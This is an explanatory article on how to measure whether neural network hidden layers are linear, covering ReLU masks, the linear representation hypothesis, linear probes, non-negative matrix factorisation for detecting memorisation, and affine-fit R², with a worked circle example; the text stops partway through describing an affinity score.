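# Measuring how linear or nonlinear neural network internal representations are

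## What it means for a hidden layer to be linear

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The first list encodes the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and the last gives the network's answer. The layers in between are the hidden layers. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the many numbers that determine what each layer does, until the answers are good. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers in a hidden layer should stand for, so researchers in the field of interpretability try to work that out afterwards. Many of their methods rely on the assumption that hidden layers are, in some sense, linear. There are several ways to test this assumption, but they measure different properties, so a layer can look linear on one measure and far from linear on another.

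### Layers, activations and ReLU

A hidden layer consists of units. For a given input, each unit puts out one number, its activation. To get these numbers, a typical layer first multiplies the incoming list x by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b. A matrix multiplication followed by adding a constant vector is an affine map. (Mathematicians reserve "linear" for the case without the constant. Most writing on neural networks ignores the difference, since the constant only shifts every result by the same amount.) The layer then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number separately. A very common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The whole layer then computes

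h = max(Wx + b, 0).

Without the nonlinear step, stacked layers could compute nothing more than a single affine map. Two affine maps in a row give W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is also affine, and the same holds for any number of layers. With ReLU, the network becomes piecewise linear. The lecture notes *Neural Networks* describe the input space as divided into flat-sided regions, each with its own affine map. The boundaries lie where some hidden unit switches on or off.

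Nearly every measurement of linearity starts from the activation matrix, a table of one layer's activations on a batch of inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. Each row is a point in activation space, which has one axis per unit, so the matrix describes a cloud of points.

### Three questions under one word

One reader of the forum post *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* asked whether the claim was about activations, weights, changes to the weights during training, or something else. Another proposed a simple test: scale a network's input and see whether the output scales with it. The poster replied that the map from input to output is clearly nonlinear and that the claim concerned the space of features inside the network. This confusion is common. A footnote in *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire,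 calls the term "linear" ambiguous and adds that some principled definitions allow curved geometry.

For a hidden layer it helps to keep three questions apart.

A layer can be called linear if its computation is close to affine on the data. *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk, 2018) makes this precise using the ReLU mask, a vector m of ones and zeros that records which units are active for a given input. Once the mask is known, setting the inactive units' weights to zero gives the same result as applying the ReLU. If all the inputs in a batch X, whose rows are the inputs, share one mask, then the activation matrix is A = XW diag(m), ignoring biases, and the layer is exactly linear on that batch. A single input always passes this test, so the test is only informative for a set of inputs, and the same layer can pass on one set and fail on another. The test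 is also strict. Two inputs whose masks differ in one unit out of a thousand fail it, even though the layer applies almost the same linear map to both, which is a reason to use graded measures as well.

*Do the activations lie in a flat subspace?* This question concerns the shape of the set of activations, regardless of how the layer produced them. A flat subspace is a line, a plane or the equivalent in more dimensions. The activations of a layer with 1,000 units always fit into a flat space of 1,000 dimensions, so finding a flat subspace that contains them is informative only if it has far fewer dimensions. The linear dimension of the activations is the number of directions needed to capture a stated share of their variance.

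A hidden layer can be called linear with respect to a given property if a linear function of its activations h recovers that property. For a numerical property, this means there are weights a and a constant c such that a·h + c matches its value. For a yes-or-no property, a·h + c must be positive exactly when the property holds, so a flat boundary separates the two groups of activations. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regressor trained on frozen activations. The result depends on the property as well as the layer.

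A layer's computation can be linear even when a property of the input cannot be read linearly from its activations. XOR, a function that takes two binary inputs and is true when they differ, is an example. On a square with corners (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the true cases sit at two opposite corners, and *Goodfellow Deep Learning* (Ma, 2025) explains that no straight line separates them from the false ones. If the four points pass through a layer without ReLU, the computation is exactly affine and the activations lie in a plane, but no linear function recovers XOR from them, because a linear function of an affine map is only another affine function of the input. An affine layer therefore cannot make a property linearly readable if it was not already. Properties like XOR can be read linearly from a later layer only because of nonlinear computation before it.

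Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, separated the questions in a simulation where they knew the true variables. They drew pairs of numbers from a square, converted each pair into 256 cosine features, and passed these to a small ReLU network. They left one copy of the network untrained and trained another, with a penalty on large weights, so that a linear function of its output features would recover the original pair. At a width of 1,024, a linear readout recovered the pair almost perfectly from both copies. The trained network's outputs lay on a flat plane, with two directions holding 99.57 per cent of the variance. The untrained network's outputs lay on a saddle, and their two leading directions held about 25 per cent. The trained network was still far from affine. On average, 2,000 test inputs fell in 1,988 different ReLU regions,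 and the local affine map varied from one input to the next.

A layer can also contain plenty of information that a linear probe cannot recover. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer, the network design behind current language models, to do division modulo 97. A transformer normally turns its final hidden states into answers with a single matrix. They replaced that matrix with a small nonlinear network, which reached about 95 per cent accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20 per cent. In some training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and the linear probe succeeded too. Saurez and colleagues conclude that linear structure appears in ordinary transformers because the later parts read the hidden states through matrices, which can pick up a feature only along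 fixed directions. This plausibly explains why simple tools work so often, but it covers only features that a matrix reads out in this way, and it takes an experiment to establish whether a particular feature is one of them.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The best-known claim about linearity is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks represent features as directions in activation space. A feature here is some property of the input, such as a text's being in Arabic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote it as a sum. If features are present with strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, and each has its own direction w₁, w₂ and so on, the activations are

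h = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

Elhage and colleagues stress that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activations is linear. So the hypothesis does not imply that the layer's computation is affine or that its linear dimension is small. In the same work, they trained small networks that stored more features than they had units by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. They call this superposition. It works when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once, and it can leave activations spread over every direction the layer has.

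The formula does not guarantee a linear readout, though people have often treated the two as equivalent. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows how far the two can differ. A linear probe for one feature also responds to any other feature whose direction overlaps with the probe's, and this interference adds up when several features are present. Suppose there are m possible features, with at most k present at a time. If any decoding method is allowed, on the order of k log(m/k) units are enough to recover them all. Linear decoding needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) units, and on the order of k² log m are enough. Ignoring logarithms, the number of units needed grows in proportion to k for nonlinear decoding and to k² for linear decoding. A layer whose size is between those two requirements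 can satisfy the formula exactly while linear probes fail to recover its features.

Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 definition, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition had mixed up two ideas. One is that every feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features add when they occur together and scale as they grow more intense. Olah thinks the second idea matters far more. In his view, interpretability research could accommodate multidimensional features with little change, but if features did not add, it would have to revisit basic questions, including how to think about a network's weights.

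The hypothesis is usually stated without specifying whether it covers all of a network's features. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes a strong form, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, that some are. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, because finding linear features, however many, doesn't show what the rest of the network is doing. In one of Smith's examples, a chess program might move knights correctly through a collection of circuits and rules of thumb without storing the rule for knights as a feature anywhere.

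Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, consider the strong form of the hypothesis false as stated. Their counterexamples include recurrent networks that store the position of a word in concentric layers, and language models that place the days of the week on a circle. The circle is less of a problem for Olah's reading of the hypothesis, because a two-dimensional feature may still add and scale. Anyone citing the circle as a counterexample therefore needs to specify which version of the hypothesis they mean.

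The weak form has the opposite problem, which is that no counterexample can refute it. One good example is enough to establish it, and a defender can always say that a feature that doesn't fit was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis, although by their count 447 new papers used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023.

### Tying the claim to a model, layer, feature and data set

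Their remedy is to ask about one case at a time instead of asking the general question. Each claim must name a model, a location in it, a feature and a data set, because the answer has varied with each of these. The model matters most obviously, since a new one brings new training data and often a new architecture, and results from its predecessor may not hold. The theoretical results that favour linear structure apply to the last layer, but experiments keep finding the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering worked best at layer 15.

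The choice of feature can change whether a layer appears linear. Researchers trained linear probes on a network that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to distinguish black discs from white were 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's reached 99 per cent at the fourth layer. The network's representation of the board therefore seemed nonlinear until the discs were labelled by player instead of colour. The choice of data set can also change the result. One set of word vectors solved 75 per cent of analogies on one test but under 30 per cent on a larger one.

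With these four things fixed, Lee and colleagues define two separate claims. The first is about formation. A feature with correct values y(x) is linearly represented if some matrix V and constant c keep the expected error small:

E[ loss(V h(x) + c, y(x)) ] ≤ ε,

where the average runs over the data set, h(x) is the activation vector at the chosen location, and ε is a tolerance stated beforehand. The claim about use is that the model's output depends on this representation. To test it, a researcher alters the representation in a specified way and checks that the output changes as it would if the feature itself had changed. The two claims need separate evidence because a property can be readable from a layer while later layers ignore it. Changing a model's behaviour does not settle what it represents either. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, broke steering vectors for 950 concepts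 down into learned features and almost never found the matching concept among them.

For a yes-or-no property, with the error rate as the loss, the formation clause requires that some linear probe reach an accuracy of at least 1 − ε. This is a specific version of the readout question, which makes it testable, but it is also quite permissive. The untrained network of Kutluozen and colleagues satisfies it for the pair of numbers in their simulation. They reserve the term "linear world model" for cases where the chosen factors also account for most of the variance in the layer, and they conclude that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a linear representation. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since Lee and colleagues define whether a linear probe can recover the information, while Kutluozen and colleagues ask whether the layer is organised around it.

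### What rests on linearity

Much of the literature invokes the hypothesis mainly to justify a tool, and the common tools depend on it in different ways. Linear probes need a linear readout. Steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, need features to be directions. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, need both, as Garg and colleagues point out. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) treats them as the hypothesis put into practice. When the assumption fails, the effects can be obvious. Goodfire trained a model to predict images of a toy car in a valley and found the car's position along a curve in activation space. Moving the activations along the curve moved the predicted car smoothly up and down the hill, while moving them in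 a straight line garbled the picture or made the car jump to another place. In a language model, the directions of a sparse autoencoder split a curve of similar-sounding words into more than twenty pieces, with labels such as words beginning with "Hor", and the similarity in sound was lost. Other evidence supports the hypothesis. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reports that about 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of some 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes trained, up to 131,072 entries. A fixed set of true directions would produce this result, but every one of these dictionaries consists of straight directions, so their agreement does not rule out curves that they all split in similar places.

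### The circle example

An artificial data set small enough to work through by hand makes it easier to compare the methods. Its inputs are points on a circle of radius 1,

(x, y) = (cos t, sin t),

with the angle t uniform between 0 and 360 degrees. Two rotated coordinates are convenient:

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2.

The hidden layer is a ReLU layer with four units, whose activations are

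max(u, 0), max(−u, 0), max(v, 0), max(−v, 0).

This fits the general form h = max(Wx + b, 0), with (x, y) as the input, weights of ±1/√2 and biases of zero. The weights are defined rather than trained, so we know exactly what the layer computes. At an angle of 30 degrees, the input is about (0.87, 0.50), which gives u ≈ 0.97 and v ≈ 0.26. The activations are then (0.97, 0, 0.26, 0) and the ReLU mask is (1, 0, 1, 0). At 120 degrees, the input is about (−0.50, 0.87), the activations are (0.26, 0, 0, 0.97) and the mask is (1, 0, 0, 1).

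The property to recover is whether x and y have the same sign (xy > 0). For example, it holds at 30 degrees but not at 120. The points where it holds fill two opposite quarters of the circle, much as the true cases of XOR occupy two opposite corners of the square.

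## Low-rank factorisation of activations

The ReLU-mask test gives only a pass or fail for a batch of inputs. Collins and colleagues wanted a graded measure for real networks, because they suspected that a network which memorises its training examples treats similar inputs less linearly than one which has learned general rules. Their method compresses a layer's activations to fewer and fewer dimensions and records how much accuracy the network keeps. The method detects memorisation well. It is much less clear that it also measures linearity, and in some cases from the circle example it does not.

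### The procedure

The method works as follows for one batch and one layer.

1. Run n inputs through the network up to the chosen layer and record the activation matrix A, with n rows and q columns. (In a convolutional layer, each position in each image supplies a row and each channel a column.)
2. Pick a small number k. Find two matrices without negative entries, U with n rows and k columns and V with k rows and q columns, that make the squared error ‖A − UV‖² as small as possible. This is non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF.
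3. Put Ã = UV in the place of A and run the rest of the network. The next layer now computes max(ÃW′, 0), where W′ is its weight matrix.
4. Record the share of the batch that the network classifies correctly.
5. Repeat for a range of values of k, plot accuracy against k, and take the area under the curve.

Each row of V is a profile, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across the units. Each row of U gives the amount of each profile used to approximate the activations for one input. At k = 1, the approximations for all inputs in the batch are multiples of a single profile. As k grows, they preserve more of the differences between inputs. A large area under the accuracy curve means that the network classifies well even with a rough approximation of its activations. The area depends on which values of k are plotted, so comparisons between networks should use the same values.

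Curves of accuracy against rank predate this method. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) trained two networks from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and looked for the directions in activation space that the two shared. They then projected a layer of 512 units onto the leading directions without retraining. Twenty-five directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512, while it took far more than 25 units to match that accuracy when the units were chosen at random or by how active they were. Such a curve measures how much of the activations the later layers use for the task. The activations may also vary in many other directions that don't affect the answer.

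### From masks to non-negative rank

The connection with linearity comes from the masks. The masks of a batch form a table of ones and zeros, with one row per input and one column per unit. If all the rows are the same, the layer is linear on the batch. Collins and colleagues argue that the simpler this table is, the closer the layer is to linear, and they measure simplicity by the rectangle cover number. A rectangle pairs a group of inputs with a group of units that are all active on every one of those inputs. Its rows and columns need not be adjacent, and rectangles may overlap. The rectangle cover number is the smallest number of rectangles that together cover all the ones. Each rectangle is like a switch for a group of units. One switch is enough if all inputs share a mask, and in the worst case every unit needs its own.

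Computing this number is hard, so they work with a quantity that can never be smaller. The rank of a matrix is the smallest k at which it is exactly a product UV, with no restriction on signs. The non-negative rank is the smallest k at which it is such a product with no negative entry in either factor. Baeckelant, Vandaele and Gillis (2026), in *Computing Lower Bounds on the Nonnegative Rank via Non-Convex Optimization Solvers*, give the short proof that it bounds the cover number from above. A product UV is a sum of k tables, each made from one column of U and one row of V. Nothing in the sum is negative, so nothing cancels, and an activation is positive exactly where at least one of the k tables is positive. The positive entries of each table form a rectangle. Hence k rectangles cover the mask table, and

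rectangle cover number ≤ non-negative rank.

The non-negative rank is no easier to find. *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization* (Vavasis, 2007) proved that finding it is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every large matrix. The procedure therefore uses approximate NMF over a range of k and judges by the network's accuracy whether an approximation is good enough. Approximate NMF can also ignore an activation of 0.0001 with almost no added error, whereas a mask counts it as fully active even though it hardly affects anything.

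By this inequality, a low non-negative rank guarantees a low cover number, but we can't infer anything about the masks from a high non-negative rank. Yet the method treats a layer that compresses badly as nonlinear.

Even the valid direction gives only a loose bound. *On the Geometric Interpretation of the Nonnegative Rank* (Gillis and Glineur, 2010) reports Michel Goemans's observation that the rows of a product with inner size k can have up to 2ᵏ different patterns of zeros, because each row combines some subset of the k profiles. With k = 6, that allows 64 patterns, enough for each of 50 inputs to have a different mask. The cover number also doesn't make the mask test less strict for a pair of inputs, because it is 2 whether their masks differ in a single unit or share no active units.

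The choice of inputs matters, and Collins and colleagues use batches from a single class. A classifier may well need a lot of nonlinearity to separate the classes, but it can treat the members of one class alike. They therefore expect a network that generalises to give images of the same class similar activations and masks from some depth onwards. If a single-class batch still compresses badly in a deep layer, they take this as evidence that the network has memorised its examples one by one.

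### Testing the argument on the circle

Take the inputs at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. At these angles u and v are both 0.71 or −0.71, so each input activates two of the four units:

| Angle | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 180° | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 270° | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

The rows for 0° and 180° add up to the same vector as the rows for 90° and 270°. Each row is therefore a linear combination of the other three, and the ordinary rank is 3.

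The non-negative rank is 4. It cannot exceed 4 because the matrix has only four columns. Four entries, one active unit for each input, show that it cannot be lower: unit 1 at 0°, unit 4 at 90°, unit 2 at 180° and unit 3 at 270°. For any two of these entries, at least one of the two units is zero at the other's input. A rectangle containing both entries would also contain that zero, so each entry needs its own rectangle. Baeckelant and colleagues call such a set of entries a fooling set, and its size is a lower bound on the non-negative rank.

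The best approximation keeps 50 per cent of the sum of squares with one profile and 75 per cent with two, whether or not negative numbers are allowed. With three, the unrestricted approximation is exact, but NMF still has an error, which disappears at k = 4. The gap between ordinary and non-negative rank can be far larger in other matrices. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) describes tables of squared distances between points on a line, whose ordinary rank stays at 3 while their non-negative rank grows without limit as points are added.

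The argument holds so far, because these four inputs have four different masks and the non-negative rank reflects that. The inputs between 50° and 130°, however, all have positive u and negative v, so they share the mask (1, 0, 0, 1) and the layer is exactly linear on the batch. The cover number is 1. But the activations run from about (1.00, 0, 0, 0.09) to (0.09, 0, 0, 1.00), and no single profile can be scaled to produce both, so the ordinary rank is 2. The non-negative rank is also 2, because it always equals the rank for matrices of rank one or two, a theorem that *Geometry of low nonnegative rank matrix completion* (Kubjas and Metsälampi, 2026) traces to Cohen and Rothblum. The second dimension comes entirely from the variety of the inputs.

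The same gap appears in research on polytopes. *Computing The Extension Complexities of All 4-Dimensional 0/1-Polytopes* (2014) gives a matrix with cover number 1 and non-negative rank 2, and explains that the two differ because the cover number depends only on where the zeros are. The gap could be very large in a real layer. If 500 units are active on every input and the inputs vary in 500 independent ways, the layer can be perfectly linear and have a cover number of 1 but a non-negative rank of 500.

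One might hope to repair the method by looking at the difference between the two ranks, on the theory that varied inputs raise both of them and only masks separate them. A second layer shows that this fails too. Give the same four inputs to four units that compute

(1.1 + x + y)/2, (1.1 − x − y)/2, (1.1 + x − y)/2 and (1.1 − x + y)/2.

All sixteen activations are positive (either 1.05 or 0.05), so ReLU changes nothing and the layer is affine on the batch. The ordinary rank is 3, because every column is a mixture of x, y and a constant. By Kubjas and Metsälampi's geometric criterion, the non-negative rank could be 3 only if some triangle contained the four inputs and stayed inside the region where all four units are non-negative. The four inputs are the corners of a square with area 2, and the region is a square with area 2.42. A triangle inside a square covers at most half its area, here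 1.21, so it can't contain all four inputs. The non-negative rank is therefore 4, even though all four inputs have the same mask.

| Batch | Different masks | Cover number | Rank | Non-negative rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 0° and 90° | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 50° to 130° | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0°, 90°, 180°, 270°, affine layer | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The second and third batches have the same rank and non-negative rank, but the layer is linear on only one of them, so these ranks can't determine whether the layer is linear on a batch. Low rank doesn't rule out curvature either. The activations for 50° to 130° lie in a plane but trace an arc of a circle.

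### PCA, NMF and random ablation as compressors

The procedure works with any compression method, and Collins and colleagues compared NMF, PCA and random ablation. PCA solves the same least-squares problem as NMF without the restriction on signs, usually after subtracting the average row. Random ablation sets randomly chosen columns of A to zero.

A standard matrix decomposition gives the best PCA approximation at every k, but NMF requires nonnegative factors, which makes finding the best approximation strongly NP-hard even at k = 2 (Vandaele, 2026, *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*). The usual NMF algorithms only search locally, so they may stop at a solution that is far from the best. A poor NMF fit can therefore lower the accuracy curve in the same way as a complicated layer would.

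PCA's reliability makes it attractive for shrinking a network. *LiteASR* (2025) applies it to speech recognition. The method runs sample recordings through the network and finds the k main directions of a layer's output, which form the columns of a matrix P. It then replaces the layer's weight matrix W with the product of two thinner matrices, WP and the transpose of P. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, choosing k = 200 reduces the number of weights from 1,000,000 to 400,000.

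Collins and colleagues compared networks with different amounts of memorisation. PCA was poorly suited to detecting memorisation because it restored good accuracy at small k in all of the networks, which left little difference between them. NMF separated the networks clearly, and random ablation also separated them, though less well.

Both PCA and NMF are sensitive to the scale of individual units. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But the unit's activations double, so the same relative error in them counts four times as much in the squared error, and the approximation at a given k shifts towards fitting that unit. Collins and colleagues point out that rank and non-negative rank are robust to rescaling, but this applies to the exact ranks, not to the approximations used to compute the curves.

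### Networks trained on random labels

Their main experiment varied how much the networks had to memorise. They trained 11-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing each training label, with probability p, by a random one. A network has to memorise random labels because no general rule predicts them. They trained ten networks with different starting weights at each of six values of p from 0 to 1, and all 60 reached perfect accuracy on their training labels. For each of the ten classes, they drew a batch of 50 images, compressed the activations of one layer at a time with NMF, and averaged the results.

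They distinguished three phases. In the early layers, up to the first layer of the third block, the areas under the curve were similar for all networks with p below 1. They call this phase feature extraction. In the next layers, up to the second layer of the fourth block, where they locate memorisation, the areas spread out, and networks with more random labels had smaller areas. In the last convolutional layer, just before the classifier, the images of each class came together again, as they must for the network to give them the same label. The networks with entirely random labels went through the same phases in earlier layers, so they look like outliers when networks are compared layer by layer.

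The last phase is the least well supported of the three. The list of architectures shows no ReLU after the final convolutional layer. If that is correct, that layer's activations can be negative, and the argument about masks doesn't apply there. Findings from other research also differ on where memorisation happens. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) cites some work that places it in the very last layers and other work that finds it in a small set of neurons spread over various layers.

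More varied inputs could also raise the non-negative rank on their own. If the batches follow the labels used in training, as they must for the argument about clustering to hold, then a batch labelled "frog" contains more trucks and ships the higher p is. Results from the early layers are evidence against the simplest version of this objection, because the more mixed batches did not produce smaller areas there. The difference therefore arises from how the networks process the images. It may still have little to do with masks, since a deep layer that has not yet merged the members of a class will have varied activations, and a high rank, even if it treats the whole batch linearly. The area would then measure clustering, which is enough for detecting memorisation.

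Collins and colleagues repeated the comparison of compressors using a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and convolutional networks on house numbers and on recordings of city sounds. NMF was again the most sensitive. As Collins and colleagues had predicted, batches of mixed classes had higher ranks than single-class batches.

The reverse experiment removed the approximation and passed on only the remainder, A − Ã. This hurt the networks without random labels most. Earlier work had found that networks that generalise well are robust to the loss of single directions, but it had removed directions at random. Such networks apparently rely on a few important directions, which are seldom picked at random.

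### Networks trained on correct labels

Random labels are an extreme case, so it is more useful to know whether the area predicts ordinary differences in generalisation. To test this, Collins and colleagues trained 96 networks on the unmodified CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes, optimisers and weight decay settings (a penalty on large weights). They compressed the final block of three convolutional layers and compared the area with the generalisation error. The correlation was −0.82 for NMF and −0.61 for random ablation. The printed value for PCA is −.064, apparently a misprint for −0.64, since the paper ranks PCA between the other two.

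NMF accounts for about 67 per cent of the variance between networks and ablation for 37 per cent. Treating the 96 networks as independent gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the correlations of roughly −0.74 to −0.88 for NMF and −0.47 to −0.72 for ablation, so NMF's advantage over ablation is probably real. Its advantage over PCA is less certain. All 96 networks were trained on one data set.

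A second test used VGG-19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The area was computed for each of 50 randomly chosen classes, using 50 training images per class, and it correlated at 0.78 with the network's accuracy on test images of that class. A simpler explanation for this than memorisation is that the pictures in some classes look more alike, which should make those classes both easier to compress and easier to recognise.

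In VGG-19, accuracy on single-class batches was higher at small k than without compression, and it fell back to normal as k increased. Collins and colleagues describe this as denoising. Because the batch contains only one class, compression pulls every image towards the class's common profile, and an image that the network would normally get wrong can get the right label because of the other images in the batch. Part of the area therefore measures how well the network classifies the typical member of a class.

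Finally, they tried using the area for early stopping, which means ending training before the network begins to overfit. They trained networks for 10,000 steps of 100 images, about 20 passes through the training set, and measured the test error every 250 steps. The test error began to rise after about the fifth pass. In the three runs they show, the NMF area first peaked almost exactly when the test loss was lowest. This would be useful because computing the area needs no separate test set. However, they smoothed the curves with a radius of two passes before looking for the peak, so each smoothed point depends on later measurements. Someone deciding when to stop would have to wait for those measurements, and two passes is a long delay when the test error starts to rise after about five.

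Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, found a related signal in the gradients of the last layer, which describe how each training example would change the weights. They measured the effective rank of these gradients, a smoothed count of the directions in use, while training networks on partly wrong labels. The effective rank rose as the networks memorised the wrong labels and fell again once the networks had fitted them. In several settings the rise began before test accuracy dropped, although here too they identified its start in retrospect. Measuring rank only once, after training, would miss this signal.

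### Controls

To check whether a layer is linear on a batch, a researcher can use the masks directly, since they are easy to record. Two useful measures are the number of distinct masks and the average number of units in which two masks differ. For the inputs from 50° to 130°, the number of distinct masks is one and the average difference is zero, whatever the rank.

A graded version of the test applies one mask m to the whole batch and replaces the activations with XW diag(m). The mask could, for example, turn on each unit that is active for most of the inputs. If accuracy stays the same, the differences between masks don't matter for the task. In the circle example, applying the mask from the input at 0° to the input at 90° gives (0.71, 0, −0.71, 0) instead of the true activations, (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71). This test would distinguish the second batch in the table above from the third, which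 rank could not do.

It also helps to factorise the layer's input, because a linear map cannot raise the ordinary rank and an affine map can raise it by at most one. The points of the circle have rank 2 and the circle layer has no biases, so the output rank of 3 for the inputs at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° proves that the ReLU acted nonlinearly on them. For the inputs from 50° to 130°, the rank is 2 before and after the layer. In a large network, the input often has nearly full rank already, so comparing exact ranks is uninformative, but one can still compare the accuracy curves for the input and output.

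Networks being compared should receive the same images. An untrained network with the same architecture gives a baseline for how much rank comes from the images and architecture alone. Fitting the profiles on other images, from several classes, prevents the label shared by a batch from leaking into the reconstruction of each image. Since NMF may stop at a poor solution, each value of k needs runs from several starting points, and the reconstruction error should be reported with the accuracy.

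### Factorising the activations of language models

The original method is poorly suited to current language models, many of which use smoother activation functions than ReLU. These functions can output slightly negative values, so there are no exact masks and NMF does not apply. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that shifting or splitting the activations to remove the negative values may distort their structure. Most of this research has therefore used semi-NMF, in which the amounts in U must still be non-negative but the profiles in V can contain negative values.

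Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-NMF to the MLP layers of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 to find interpretable features. These layers process each word position separately. They extracted 100 to 400 profiles per layer and kept only the largest entries of each profile, so each represents a small group of neurons that are active together. A language model described the texts on which each profile was strongest, then wrote new sentences with and without the described concept. More than three quarters of the profiles responded more to the sentences with the concept. Amplifying profiles steered the studied models' writing better than sparse autoencoders did, and often matched or beat a method trained on labelled examples.

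The profiles for the days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and some other neurons appeared in only one day's profile. Amplifying the core neurons in GPT-2 Large made all seven day names more likely. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day made that day's name more likely and most of the others less likely. This is fairly direct evidence that activations combine by addition, as the linear representation hypothesis requires, at least for this group of concepts.

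It is less clear how far the approach scales. Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 profiles per layer, while sparse autoencoders often have tens of thousands, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes systematic comparisons at large scale as still limited. *DUNE* (2026) uses PCA and semi-NMF as baselines. PCA gave the same answer every time on the same data, while semi-NMF required searching over learning rates and sparsity penalties, and cutting the data to 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fit into the processor's memory.

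PCA compresses activations from some parts of a language model much better than others. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports measurements on ten million activation vectors from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The output of the attention component, which moves information between word positions, had an effective rank of about 60 per cent of its width. The effective rank was about 90 per cent of the width for both the MLP output and the residual stream, the running total to which all components add their results.

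Semi-NMF cannot replace NMF in the argument about masks. Its profiles may contain negative numbers, so contributions can cancel, and a zero in the activations no longer restricts which profiles are present. The remaining restriction, that the mixture weights are non-negative, is very weak. Any point in r dimensions is a non-negative mixture of r + 1 vectors, namely one along each axis and one pointing opposite to their sum. A matrix of rank r therefore always has an exact semi-NMF with r + 1 profiles, unless sparsity is also required. As a result, the curve of semi-NMF accuracy against k is close to the PCA curve and contains almost no information about which units the inputs switch on.

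## How close a layer's own computation is to an affine map

### Fitting an affine map

Factorising the activations describes a layer's output but not how the layer produced it. A more direct test compares what goes in with what comes out. Record a layer's inputs x and outputs h for a set of samples, find the matrix A and constant b that bring Ax + b closest to h in squared error, and compute

R² = 1 − (squared error of the fit) / (squared deviation of the outputs from their mean).

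R² is the share of the output's variance that the affine map explains. It is 1 if the layer is exactly affine on the data and 0 if the best affine map does no better than always predicting the mean. The fit is ordinary linear regression, which has an exact solution and works for any kind of layer. Varied inputs don't distort R² the way they distort rank. In the circle example, the inputs between 50° and 130° share one ReLU mask, so R² is 1 for them.

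On the full circle, R² is about 0.84. To see why, write the first activation as

max(u, 0) = u/2 + |u|/2.

The first term, u/2, is linear in x and y. The second is uncorrelated with both, so the best affine map replaces it with its mean, 1/π. The variance of u/2 is 0.125 and that of the whole activation is 1/4 − 1/π² ≈ 0.149, so the affine map explains 0.125/0.149 ≈ 0.84 of the variance. By symmetry, the other three units give the same result.

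The missing 16 per cent contains everything that makes the property xy > 0 linearly readable. Since xy = (u² − v²)/2, the property holds exactly when |u| is larger than |v|. The first two activations add up to |u| and the last two to |v|, so it is enough to check whether

h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ > 0.

In the affine fit, each pair adds up to 2/π for every input, and the difference is always zero. The fit has lost the one thing the layer was useful for, although someone who saw only the R² of 0.84 might reasonably call the layer mostly linear. R² weights each direction by its variance, but later layers may depend on a direction that varies little.

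R² can also be misleadingly high when the affine map is fit to too few samples. A map with 1,000 inputs can fit 500 samples perfectly whatever the layer does, so researchers should compute R² on samples they did not use for the fit.

### The affinity score

Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2023), in *From Alexnet to Transformers*, proposed a different score for image networks. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. Calculating the score for one activation function takes four steps, starting from its input values X and output values Y.

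1. Compute the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of X and Y.
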